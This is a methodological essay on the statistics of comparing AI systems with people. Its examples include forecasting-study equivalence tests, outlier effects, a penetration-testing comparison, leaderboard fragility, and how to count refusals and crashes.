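The know-nothing forecaster would not have passed the test on these 31 questions, because the data were too noisy. A recalculation shows that it would have needed about 500 questions for an 80% chance of passing. More data would therefore make this forecaster more likely to count as equivalent to the human crowd, which is a strange property for a test of forecasting skill.

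Margins based on Cohen's d easily lead to this kind of result. The standard deviation in the formula describes how much Brier scores vary from question to question, and a lot of that variation is luck, because even an excellent forecaster who says 80% will be wrong one time in five. A noisier measure has a larger standard deviation and therefore a wider margin. It would have been better to set the margin in Brier points, based on how much loss of accuracy a user could tolerate.

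The next table gives recalculated results for other margins, using the same gap of 0.008 and standard error of 0.041. The last column shows the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing if the two crowds were truly equal.

| Margin | Reason for choosing it | Larger one-sided p | Passes? | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.081 | Half a standard deviation (published) | 0.04 | Yes | 70 |
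| 0.060 | Human crowd's whole lead over always saying 50% | 0.10 | No | 120 |
| 0.030 | Half of that lead | 0.29 | No | 480 |
| 0.016 | A tenth of a standard deviation | 0.42 | No | 1,700 |

The largest margin that is easy to defend is probably 0.03, and the study was far too small for it. Even with the published margin and two truly equal crowds, a test on 31 questions would have passed only about one time in four. It passed here because the observed gap happened to be very close to zero.

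The last row of the table uses the margin stated in the February 2024 version of the paper, a tenth of a standard deviation. But the test statistics in that version were 2.63 and −2.25. With a standard error of 0.041, those values correspond to a margin of 0.10 in Brier score, about six times as wide as the 0.016 in the text. The researchers later corrected a coding error in this test and adopted the margin of 0.081.

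Schoenegger and colleagues also softened their wording. They originally wrote in the subtitle of *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* that the models' predictions "Match Human Crowd Accuracy", and in the abstract that the two crowds were "statistically equivalent". In the published version, they changed "match" to "rival" and "equivalent" to "indistinguishable". More importantly, and to their credit, they added that bounds of 0.08 "are wide" and that they could not identify a narrow null effect. Unfortunately, they put this in the results section, so people who read only the abstract will see "statistically indistinguishable" and 925 forecasters without the caveat.

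### One bad model and 78 pairs

The third registered test asked whether the 12 individual models and the human crowd differed in accuracy at all.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score | Standard deviation | Variance (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| GPT-4 (with Bing) | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| Bard (PaLM 2) | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.029 |
| Human crowd | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.036 |
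| Falcon-180B | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.017 |
| Claude 2 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| Solar-0-70B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.029 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| Coral (Command) | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.160 |

The researchers used an analysis of variance, which tests many groups at once. Its F statistic compares how much the groups' averages differ with how much they would differ by chance:

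F = number of questions × variance of the group averages / average variance within groups

If all groups are equally accurate, F is usually close to 1. The paper reports F(12, 354) = 2.64 with p = 0.002, which is strong evidence that the forecasters were not all equally accurate. It then compares all 78 pairs of the 13 forecasters using Tukey's test, which corrects for the number of comparisons. Every significant difference involved Coral, a model from Cohere. Coral did worse than the human crowd and several other models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

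Coral's average of 0.38 is much worse than always saying 50%. Its standard deviation of 0.40 is more than twice that of most other models, which suggests that it was often nearly certain and sometimes completely wrong. (A forecast of 99% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.98.)

The published averages and standard deviations are enough to reconstruct the test. With Coral included, the variance of the 13 averages is 0.0032 and the average variance within groups is 0.0354, so 31 scores per forecaster would give F = 31 × 0.0032 / 0.0354 = 2.8. But some models failed to answer some questions, and the reported degrees of freedom imply an average of about 28 scores per forecaster, which lowers F to about 2.6. The reconstruction is consistent with the published F of 2.64, which lies between these values.

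| Recalculated | With Coral | Without Coral |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the averages | 0.0032 | 0.0011 |
| Average variance within groups | 0.0354 | 0.0250 |
| F | 2.6 to 2.8 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| p | about 0.002 | about 0.2 |
| Gap a pair needed to be significant | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Largest gap between any two forecasters | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Without Coral, the overall difference in accuracy among the twelve models is no longer significant. The original result was mostly due to Coral's low accuracy.

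The other models were not necessarily equally good. The standard analysis of variance assumes that all groups have the same spread, which is plainly false here. Welch's version drops that assumption and gives more weight to forecasters with consistent scores, such as GPT-4. With this test, p is about 0.02 with Coral included and about 0.05 without it. So there is some sign of real differences among the other models, but the answer depends on which reasonable test you choose.

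Coral also made those differences harder to find. Tukey's test judges every pair against the same pooled error, which averages the variance within all 13 groups. Coral alone supplied about a third of the total, and so it raised the standard that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to meet to be declared different from each other, although it has nothing to do with either of them. The gap a pair needed is:

4.7 × √(0.0354/31) ≈ 0.16

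The 4.7 comes from a statistical table and allows for the 78 comparisons. Without Coral, a gap would have had to be about 0.13 to be significant. The largest gap among the other 12 forecasters was 0.10, between GPT-4 at 0.15 and the two models at 0.25, so no other pair would have differed significantly in this test even with Coral removed.

The gap of 0.10 between GPT-4 and Llama 2 could have been significant in a better analysis. Like the comparison between the two crowds, this one ignores that the scores come from the same questions. Language models trained on similar text probably find the same questions hard, so pairing should help more here than it did between models and people. The paper doesn't list each model's score on each question, but if the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the gap required for significance would have been about 0.11 with Coral in the pooled error and 0.09 without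 it. GPT-4 would then have been significantly better than Llama 2 only with Coral left out. One outlier can therefore make the overall effect significant while hiding differences between the other models.

The error term matters even for a single pair. Without correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between GPT-4 and Llama 2 gives p of about 0.006 using only those two models' standard deviations, and about 0.04 using the pooled error that includes Coral. Most of that increase is due to Coral's bad forecasts. Neither p-value should be taken at face value, since this is one of the largest gaps among many, and correcting for the 66 pairs without Coral would make even the lower one non-significant.

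The gap of 0.16 required for significance is very large on this scale. GPT-4 scored 0.15, so even a forecaster with a perfect score of 0 would not have been significantly better. If GPT-4 and Llama 2 truly differed by 0.10, their observed gap would have reached 0.16 only about one time in twenty. The design therefore made it almost certain that no pair of models without Coral would differ significantly, whatever their real abilities.

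Schoenegger and colleagues interpret this part correctly. They had hoped to learn, for example, whether internet access helps, and they report no evidence either way. In the same table, only Coral was significantly worse than the human crowd, but that doesn't show that each of the other 11 models matched it. Those 11 include GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which scored 0.25, the same as always predicting 50%.

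The design also made it hard to test the idea in the title, that a crowd of models is wiser than its members. The model crowd's average of 0.20 was better than that of nine of the 12 models, but GPT-4 alone scored 0.15. None of these differences was significant after correction. For GPT-4, p was 0.08 before correction and 0.46 after it. Combining the models may have helped compared with choosing one at random, and it may have hurt compared with just using the best one. (Coral did little damage to the model crowd itself, because a median mostly ignores one extreme forecast.)

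### How many questions would have been enough

All three results depend on the number of questions. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, criticises the study for using a small set of questions, which limits its statistical power. Lu also cites a calculation in which a forecaster with moderate added noise beat a perfect forecaster in 24% of 50-question tournaments.

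Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their limitations section and explain the trade-off. They could have used many more questions by choosing ones that were already resolved, but the models, or the websites some of them could search, might already have contained the answers. The researchers would also have had no human forecasts made at the same time as the models' forecasts. Choosing live questions was reasonable, but it meant that the study could find only very large differences.

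The variation between questions in this study gives a rough idea of what a larger one would need. Recalculated from the paired scores, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between the crowds takes:

| True difference in Brier score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 110 |
| 0.03 | 440 |
| 0.02 | 1,000 |

The smaller differences are the realistic ones. In another 2024 study, by Halawi and colleagues, an AI system trailed the human crowd by 0.03. FutureSearch points out that Halawi and colleagues treat 0.02 as a large margin elsewhere in the paper.

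Lu tested newer models, from 2024 and 2025, on 464 Metaculus questions. Each model's standard error was between about 0.010 and 0.014, compared with 0.022 for the model crowd in the earlier study. These errors are small enough to clearly distinguish the best model, o3, which scored 0.135, from GPT-4o, which scored 0.188.

But the human side of that comparison is weaker. Lu compares o3's score with human crowd scores of 0.149 and 0.121 from two other studies, which used different questions, and acknowledges that such scores are not directly comparable. o3 did better than one crowd and worse than the other. Expert forecasters answered some of the same questions as the models, but only 157 in the main set and 41 in a smaller one. The earlier study had far too few questions, only 31, but the human crowd and the language models had both answered all of them.

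## How one very weak or very strong system changes a group result

In the forecasting study, one model, Coral, accounted for most of the significant difference between forecasters. A single system can have this much influence because most studies test only a few. If a study tests five agents and counts each as one observation, each agent makes up a fifth of the AI average, however unusual its score.

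### How far one score moves the average

If one of k systems scores x, including it lowers the group's average by:

(average of the other systems − x) / k

A negative answer means that the system raises the average. Suppose the other systems average 60% and one very weak system scores 10%.

| Systems in the group | Average with the weak system |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47.5% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 57.5% |
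| 100 | 59.5% |

In the version of the invented study where one agent crashes, its score of 2% lowers the agents' average from 68.7% to 52%, which turns a 9-point lead for the agents into an 8-point lead for the people.

### Why a more extreme score can weaken the evidence

An extreme score also widens the standard error. With the crashed agent included, the gap has a standard error of 16.9 points and p is 0.67. Without it, the standard error is 2.8 points and the agents' lead is significant, with p = 0.005. (That p-value is overconfident, because the three remaining scores are nearly identical and so a poor guide to how much agents vary.)

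An extreme score often weakens the evidence, even if it points in the same direction as the others. Derrick, Broad and colleagues (2017) demonstrate this in *The Impact of an Extreme Observation in a Paired Samples Design*. In their example, five differences are 8, 10, 0, 3 and 6, and a sixth varies. We can think of these as six agents' leads over the average person.

| Sixth difference | Average of all six | t | p |
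|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.0 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 5.7 | 3.84 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 7.0 | 3.24 | 0.02 |
| 23 | 8.3 | 2.55 | 0.05 |
| 37 | 10.7 | 1.95 | 0.11 |

As the sixth agent improves from 7 to 37, the average lead nearly doubles but stops being significant. Beyond a certain point, the standard error grows faster than the average lead, so the t-statistic falls.

If the sixth value grew without limit, t would approach 1. Suppose one of n values, x, is so large that the others are negligible:

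1. The average is x/n.
2. The large value lies x(n − 1)/n above the average, and each of the other n − 1 values lies x/n below it. The squares of these distances add up to x²(n − 1)/n.
3. Dividing by n − 1 gives a variance of x²/n, so the standard deviation is x/√n.
4. Dividing the standard deviation by √n gives a standard error of x/n.
5. So t = (x/n) / (x/n) = 1.

If x is very negative, t approaches −1. Neither 1 nor −1 is significant at the 0.05 level, and with six observations p would be 0.36. Percentage scores are bounded, but t starts falling long before x becomes that extreme. In *An outlier in an independent samples design*, Derrick (2018) found the same pattern in Welch's test for two groups. The effect was worst when the extreme value belonged to the smaller, more variable group, which in a human–AI comparison is often the AI systems.

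Wisler and Ghosh (2026), in *Outliers (typically) cannot cause type I errors in one-sample/paired t-tests*, calculated which added value would raise t the most. If the average of n existing values is m times their standard deviation, t is largest when the new value is (n − 1)/(n × m) standard deviations above that average. In the example above, this is about 7.7, close to where t peaks in the table.

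With fewer than about 15 observations, they found that a value more than two standard deviations from the mean never made a result more significant than an ordinary value could have. In 50 real sets of paired data, they also found no outlier that caused significance in this sense. In a small group of systems, a lone outlier is therefore more likely to hide a difference than to create one. But their result covers only one-sample and paired tests, and not cases with several extreme systems at once.

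### Ten professionals and eight AI systems

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and eight AI systems look for security weaknesses in a university's computer network, with its permission. Each participant's total score combined the severity and technical complexity of the weaknesses they found.

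The professionals scored 111.4, 90.0, 85.8, 68.4, 65.0, 53.0, 48.0, 39.0, 26.4 and 25.4. Two of the AI systems were versions of ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built, and the other six already existed.

| AI system | Model | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Several, including Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 |
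| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 19.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | No findings (declined) |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | No findings (declined) |
| Incalmo | GPT-5 | No findings (stalled) |

According to the abstract, ARTEMIS came second overall and outperformed nine of the ten professionals, which is true of the better version of ARTEMIS. Whether the AI systems as a group did worse than the professionals depends heavily on which systems are in the group. The next table is recalculated from the published scores and does not appear in the paper.

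| AI systems included | Average AI score | People's lead | Standard error | p (Welch's test) | p (rank test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions of ARTEMIS | 74.2 | −13.0 | 22.8 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| The five with findings | 46.0 | 15.2 | 16.4 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| The same five without the top agent | 33.7 | 27.5 | 11.8 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| All eight, with three zeros | 28.8 | 32.5 | 14.8 | 0.045 | 0.03 |
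| The six existing systems | 13.6 | 47.6 | 11.1 | < 0.001 | 0.001 |

The same study can therefore support "no significant difference", "people did significantly better" or even a small lead for the AI systems.

Removing the top agent leaves only the four low-scoring ones, which increases the people's lead by 12 points and reduces the standard error by more than a quarter. Both changes were needed to make the result significant.

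Adding the three zeros has a similar effect on the p-value, which falls from 0.38 to 0.19 with one zero, 0.09 with two and 0.045 with all three. (Whether a refusal should count as zero depends on what the comparison is meant to measure.)

The rank test, also called the Mann–Whitney test, uses only the order of the scores. It counts how often an agent beats a person across all possible pairs, which is 16 times out of 50 for the five ranked agents. The result is the same whether the top agent scored 95.2 or 110, because it would beat the same nine people. Without that agent, p is 0.08 in the rank test and 0.04 in Welch's test, so even whether the other four did significantly worse depends on the choice of test.

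The result also depends on the scoring. Severe weaknesses earned many more points than minor ones, which spread out the scores at the top. If we count valid findings instead of points, the people averaged 6.9 and the five agents 5.4 (p ≈ 0.34). Removing the top agent lowers p to about 0.08.

These p-values show how fragile the group comparison is, but they don't support conclusions about AI in general. Each system apparently ran only once, and the eight systems were not a random sample from a wider population. They are also far from independent, since five used GPT-5 and the other three used Claude Sonnet 4 for at least part of the work. The software around the model clearly mattered, because the GPT-5 systems' scores ranged from 0 to 53.2.

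Lin and colleagues did not run these tests, and they acknowledge that their samples were too small to give adequate statistical power. With the five ranked agents, the minimum detectable difference is about 50 points, compared with the professionals' average score of 61.

A single finding could also have changed the ranking. The top agent finished 5.2 points ahead of the next professional, and a critical weakness was worth 8 points for severity alone, so one more would have moved that professional past the agent into second place.

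### Leaving out one system at a time

A leave-one-out analysis repeats the comparison once for each system, with that system removed. For the five ranked agents it gives:

| Agent removed | People's lead | Standard error | p (Welch's test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 16.4 | 0.38 |
| ARTEMIS (several models) | 27.5 | 11.8 | 0.04 |
| ARTEMIS (GPT-5) | 17.0 | 19.7 | 0.43 |
| Codex | 13.4 | 19.7 | 0.53 |
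| CyAgent (Claude Sonnet 4) | 9.6 | 18.4 | 0.62 |
| CyAgent (GPT-5) | 8.6 | 17.8 | 0.65 |

Only removing the top agent changes the conclusion. Removing the highest-scoring professional, who had done a lot of preparation before the official start, would reduce the people's lead to 9.7 points, with p = 0.56.

Leave-one-out tables can also show that a result holds without its most influential system. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) studies whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. Its main association, pooled across four models, is 5.19 standard errors from zero (z = 5.19). Removing the most influential model, GLM-5.3, lowers z to 2.24, but the association is still significant (p = 0.025).

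But GLM-5.3 supplied 1,000 of the 1,600 observations. Losing that much data would have lowered z to about 3.2 even if the association had stayed the same. A leave-one-out table should therefore include the estimates as well as the p-values, so that readers can distinguish an influential system from one that merely supplied a lot of data.

Another common diagnostic is Cook's distance, which the statistician R. Dennis Cook proposed in 1977. It measures how much a model's fitted values change when the analyst drops one observation:

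Cook's distance = sum of squared changes in the fitted values / (number of estimated parameters × residual variance)

In a comparison of two groups, the fitted values are the group averages. The top agent and the top professional both scored about 50 points above their own group's average, but the agent's Cook's distance is 0.45 and the professional's is 0.18 because there were five agents and ten professionals. A common rule of thumb is to flag values above 4 divided by the number of observations. That threshold is 0.27 here, so only the agent exceeds it. Cook's distance measures a score's effect on the group averages, not on the p-value, so a leave-one-out table is usually more informative when there are only a few systems.

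### Why the usual outlier rules fail

Many researchers call a score an outlier if it lies more than three standard deviations from the average. No score can meet this rule in a group of ten or fewer systems, because an extreme score also increases the standard deviation. In a group of k systems, a score can lie at most (k − 1)/√k standard deviations from the average, which is 1.5 for four systems, 1.79 for five and 2.85 for ten.

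Two outliers can also hide each other, which statisticians call masking. In an example from the statistics software company GraphPad, a standard outlier test detects a single extreme value but detects nothing once a second is added. Leaving out one system at a time can fail in the same way if two systems are extreme in the same direction. Eight systems form only 28 pairs, so an analyst can try removing every pair.

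A better rule uses medians, which extreme scores barely affect. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, a study of how researchers evaluate machine translation, apply it as follows:

1. Find the median score.
2. Find each system's distance from that median, take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.483. For scores that follow a bell curve, this is close to the standard deviation.
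3. Divide each system's distance from the median score by the result of step 2, and flag any system above 2.5.

Among the five ranked agents in the penetration-testing study, the top agent has a value of 2.54, which barely makes it an outlier. Including the three systems with no findings as zeros lowers its value to 2.31, and it is no longer an outlier.

Even when a rule flags a system as an outlier, that isn't a reason to delete it. The top agent's score was a real result and probably the most important one in the study. Derrick argues that keeping an outlier needs as much scrutiny as removing it, because researchers can use either choice to get a significant result. Reporting the comparison with and without the outlier avoids this problem.

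### What medians and trimmed means hide

Researchers can also reduce the effect of extreme scores by using a trimmed mean, which drops the same share of scores from each end before averaging. With five systems, trimming 10% from each end removes no scores, while trimming 20% removes the highest and the lowest. In the penetration-testing study, the 20% trimmed mean is 59.9 for the people and 38.5 for the five ranked agents.

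The median was 59.0 for the people and 38.6 for those agents.

| AI systems included | People's lead in averages | People's lead in medians |
|---|---|---|
| The five with findings | 15.2 | 20.4 |
| The same five without the top agent | 27.5 | 27.9 |
| All eight, with three zeros | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| The six existing systems | 47.6 | 49.3 |

Removing the top agent changes the gap in averages by 12.3 points and the gap in medians by 7.5, so using the median somewhat limits the influence of one extreme score. But the gap still ranges from 20 to 49 points depending on which systems are included, and researchers have to make that choice whichever summary they use.

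The median also discards information that may matter. The agents' median would still be 38.6 if the top agent had scored 54 instead of 95.2. Someone worried about cyberattacks presumably cares more about the best available system than a typical one, since an attacker can choose which to use. A hospital choosing between diagnostic systems would want to know if one failed badly, and the median might not show that either.

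In Derrick's simulations, the Mann–Whitney test, which is a rank test, was not reliably accurate when there was an outlier and the two groups differed in size and spread.

### One system can produce or reverse a correlation

Researchers often ask whether two measures agree across models, for example whether systems that do well on a benchmark also do well at real work. With few systems, a single one can determine the answer. Suppose five systems have these scores:

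| System | Benchmark score | Real-work score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 64 |
| B | 82 | 60 |
| C | 84 | 62 |
| D | 86 | 58 |
| E | 40 | 20 |

Across all five systems, the usual (Pearson) correlation between benchmark scores and performance at real work is 0.97, with p of about 0.005, but this result depends on system E, which is very weak. Without E, the correlation is −0.8, so the better systems on the benchmark tend to do slightly worse at the work. The benchmark separates a very bad system from four good ones, but it wouldn't help a buyer choose between the good ones.

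A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, is 0.1 across all five systems. It is less sensitive to how far E lies from the others, but four or five systems are too few to estimate any correlation reliably.

Mathur and colleagues found equally large changes in real data. They measured how well automatic metrics for scoring machine translations agreed with human ratings across translation systems. For Gujarati to English, one metric's correlation with the human ratings rose from −0.57 to 0.82 when one of the 11 systems was removed. For English to German, the same metric's correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01 when two of the 22 systems were removed.

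In the German case, the metric correctly gave a terrible system a low score, which made the metric look useful for comparing the other systems. In the Gujarati case, the metric scored a bad system too high, and removing that system hides the metric's failure. Mathur et al. therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

The statistical problem is not specific to these translation systems from 2019. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) found that removing outlying texts, rather than systems, raised some correlations between metrics and human judgments and lowered others.

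### Finding the few observations that reverse a result

With eight systems, an analyst can try every possible removal, but this quickly becomes impossible with individual answers or votes. There are more than a billion ways to remove four observations from 400, and at one second each, checking them all would take over 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a shortcut:

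1. Give every observation a weight of 1, where a weight of 0 would mean dropping it.
2. Calculate how quickly the result changes as each weight changes. Call this slope ψ.
3. Estimate the effect of dropping a set of observations as minus the sum of their slopes.
4. Sort the slopes and choose the observations whose removal should change the result most.
5. Remove them and run the real analysis again.

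Because of the last step, any reversal the method finds is certain. But the method can miss reversals, because it finds its candidates by approximation. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes cases where such approximations performed poorly, including some in hierarchical models. They also work badly when one observation is a large share of the data. Dropping the top agent in the penetration-testing study lowers the agents' average by 12.3 points, but the approximation gives a fall of only 49.2/5 = 9.8.

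Broderick and colleagues applied the method to published economics papers. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one of the 16,500 observations changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Other results held even after 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

A result with a small standard error can still reverse when a small share of the data is removed. Suppose people and an AI system answer a million questions, and people lead by an average of 0.01 standard deviations. The standard error is 0.001, so the lead is ten standard errors and highly significant. But if the differences follow a bell curve, removing the 1% of questions most favourable to people lowers the average by about 0.027 standard deviations, which puts the AI ahead. More data would shrink the standard error but wouldn't prevent this reversal.

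Broderick and colleagues suggest treating fragile results as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations, rather than discarding them. In this example, a slightly different mix of questions could reverse the result.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, used this method on rankings of language models. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine a score for each model through the Bradley–Terry formula:

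probability that model A beats model B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Removing two votes from a historical set of 57,477 changed which model came first. The top two models were preview versions of GPT-4, and the two removed votes were the second-place model's losses to models ranked 43rd and 45th. The ranking formula treats such losses as very unlikely, so they lower a model's score more than losses to a close rival would.

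Huang and colleagues confirmed the change by recalculating the whole ranking. They did the same for other sets of votes:

| Votes by people | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

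They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also included only six models, so the top ones may have been further apart.

The Chatbot Arena result is less serious than it sounds, because the method looks for the most damaging votes to remove. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The top two models were practically tied, so it was a mistake to attach much importance to which came first. The ranking may still have distinguished the leaders from the models in 43rd and 45th place.

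### When a third system changes who is ahead

Adding a system can also change how the others rank, even if their scores stay the same. This can happen on leaderboards that use the mean win rate, which is the share of other participants that each one beats, averaged across tasks.

Suppose agent A beats a group of people on three of five tasks, so its win rate is 60% and theirs is 40%. Agent B then joins the comparison. It loses to the people on all five tasks but beats A on the two tasks where A lost to the people.

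| | Against people | Against A | Against B | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 of 5 | – | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| People | – | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 70% |
| Agent B | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | – | 20% |

Adding one weak AI agent to a comparison can move the people into first place. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) found a real example of a weak system changing a ranking in HELM, a broad collection of language tests. The top two models at the time, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the ranking included the weaker Cohere Medium. Perlitz and colleagues expect this to be common, because companies often release several sizes of a model with similar strengths, and the largest beats the smaller ones on almost every task.

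Rankings based on votes can also depend on which models are included. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, recalculated a ranking of 55 models from over 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes, with and without each family of models. Including a family could shift another model by one to four places relative to the rest. Some of this shift came from the change in the number of votes, since removing the same number at random also moved models, but random removal could not account for all of it.

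*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes comparing any two participants by counting the tasks on which each does at least as well as the other, which avoids this problem. By that count, agent A beats the people by three tasks to two, whether or not agent B is on the leaderboard.

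## Which systems and which people belong in the comparison

In the penetration-testing study, the people's lead over the AI systems ranged from −13 to 48 points, depending on which systems were included. Researchers can't use a statistical test to choose the right figure, because the figures correspond to different questions. Once they have settled on a question, they can usually work out which systems to include in the comparison.

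Drug researchers use the term estimand for the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including whom and what it covers. *Current developments of the estimand concept* lists the five parts that international guidelines for drug trials require: the treatments, the population of patients, the outcome measured for each patient, the summary that compares the groups, and the handling of events that disrupt the plan, such as patients stopping the drug. In a human–AI comparison, the disruptive events are refusals, crashes and people giving up. The population includes the people, the tasks and, for claims about AI in general, the systems.

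### Four questions with four answers

Suppose people average 60% on a test and four AI systems also take it.

| System | Score | Share of all AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model | 80% | 5% |
| Standard paid model | 65% | 25% |
| Free model | 50% | 70% |
| Retired model | 37% | 0% |

If the question is what the best available system can do, the estimand is the gap between the average person and the strongest system on the market, so AI leads by 20 points. Weak and outdated systems don't belong in this comparison. If the strongest system crashes, researchers should repair it and run it again. If it refuses, they should try to find out what it could have done, especially if they are worried about misuse, since an attacker may find a way around the refusal.

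If the question is what a typical user gets, each system should count in proportion to its use. The weighted average is 55%, so people lead by 5 points. The free model is weak but gets the most weight, and an outdated model belongs in the comparison as long as people use it. Refusals and crashes count too, because users run into them. Reliable figures on use are hard to get.

Whether current AI as a class matches people depends on which models are included. The three current models average 65%, 5 points above people, but adding the retired model lowers the average to 58%, which is below people. Researchers therefore need a rule for which models to include, such as "every model released in the past year that the public can use". Systems that perform poorly, refuse tasks or crash belong if they meet the rule, but outdated ones don't.

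**Does one named system match people?** If the claim is about the free model, people lead by 10 points and the other three systems are irrelevant. The named system can be weak or outdated, as long as the paper gives its version and the date. Its refusals and crashes count if the claim is about the product as sold.

The question about AI as a class is probably the least useful of the four. Few decisions depend on the average of several models, since nobody has to use them all. And one system that can do a task refutes the claim that AI can't do it, however badly the others perform.

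### Refusals, crashes and missing answers

Researchers can count a failed attempt as zero, drop it, or report separately how often the system finished and how good its finished work was. Clinical trials have a similar problem with patients who stop taking their medicine. The usual solution is the intention-to-treat principle, which *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes as analysing patients by the treatment they were randomly assigned. Patients who stop taking the drug therefore stay in the drug group. They are often the ones it isn't helping, so leaving them out would make the drug look better than it is.

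Dropping failed attempts can inflate an AI system's score in the same way. Suppose a test has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. People and the system each solve 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard tasks they finish, but the system crashes on half of the hard tasks.

| Treatment of the 20 crashes | System | People |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 64% | 74% |
| Drop them for the system only | 80% | 74% |
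| Drop the same tasks for both sides | 80% | 80% |

Counting crashes as wrong shows how the system would do if someone gave it all the work. Dropping the same tasks for both sides shows how good the system's answers are when it produces them. The middle row compares scores on different sets of tasks, and the system is ahead there only because its score leaves out many of the hard ones. A paper that reports an 80% completion rate and both sides' accuracy on the completed tasks gives readers most of what they need.

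The analogy with clinical trials is limited because a patient who stops taking a painkiller still has pain that a doctor can measure, while a crashed run leaves nothing to grade. *The estimands framework* makes the same point about death, which this approach can't handle because there is no outcome left to measure. Giving a crash zero is closer to what drug researchers call a composite strategy, in which the event becomes part of the outcome. *A narrative review of estimands in drug development and regulatory evaluation* gives the example of assigning the worst value. Choosing that value is a judgment about how bad the failure is. A confident wrong answer may do more harm than a crash, but most tests score both as zero.

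*The estimands framework* also advises choosing a strategy for each type of event, rather than one for the whole study. The main types in AI testing are quite different from one another:

- **Refusals.** A system that refuses legitimate work has failed its user. But if a responsible professional would also refuse, the refusal is the right answer, for people as well as AI. Researchers who want to measure ability can use what *From Concept to Claim* describes as a hypothetical strategy, which estimates the result if the event had not happened. In AI testing, they can sometimes observe that result directly by running a version without the restriction.
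- **Crashes.** If the system's own scaffold fails, the crash is part of its performance. If the researchers' server fails, they should run the task again. They need a limit on reruns, because repeating only the failures gives a system extra chances.
- **Format errors.** These matter if another program has to read the answer. Otherwise it's better to grade the content, as a teacher would if a student wrote a sentence where one word was enough.
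- **Missing answers with no known cause.** The safest course is to report a range. If 64 of 100 answers are right and 20 are missing, the true score is between 64% and 84%. People's 74% is inside that range, so the data can't show who did better.

### Seven models and 400 people

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, compared people with AI as a class. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about short texts, most of them about who had kissed, hugged or deceived whom. Seven models answered every question six times, three times with no length limit and three times with an instruction to answer in one word. Each of 400 people answered 20 of the questions three times.

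Dentella and colleagues compared people with seven AI models from 2023 and early 2024, so the models' scores are out of date. ChatGPT-4 got 83% right, Falcon and Llama 2 got 66%, and Bard did worse than chance. The seven models together were not significantly better than chance, while people averaged about 90%. The researchers concluded that AI models fall short of human understanding of language.

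Their statistical analysis treats each model as one participant, which is correct for a claim about models as a class. However, it uses a single estimate of how much participants differ, which comes almost entirely from the 400 people. That estimate could easily be wrong for models, whose scores ranged from below chance to 83%.

Dentella and colleagues anticipated the objection that AI should be represented by its best model. They replied that the best model should then be compared with the best-performing people. In their data, 51 people answered everything correctly, but ChatGPT-4 did not.

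The demand for equal treatment is reasonable if the claim is about the limits of what each side can do. But the 51 perfect scores are weak evidence of exceptional people. If all 400 people had the same 90% chance on every question, and always repeated their first answer, about 49 would get all 20 questions right by luck (0.9²⁰ = 12%). Only about six would get 40 out of 40. By the same calculation, 400 copies of ChatGPT-4 answering 20 questions each would produce about ten perfect scores.

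There are also far more people than models. If ability followed the same bell curve in both groups, the best of 400 people would typically be about 3 standard deviations above average, and the best of seven models only about 1.4.

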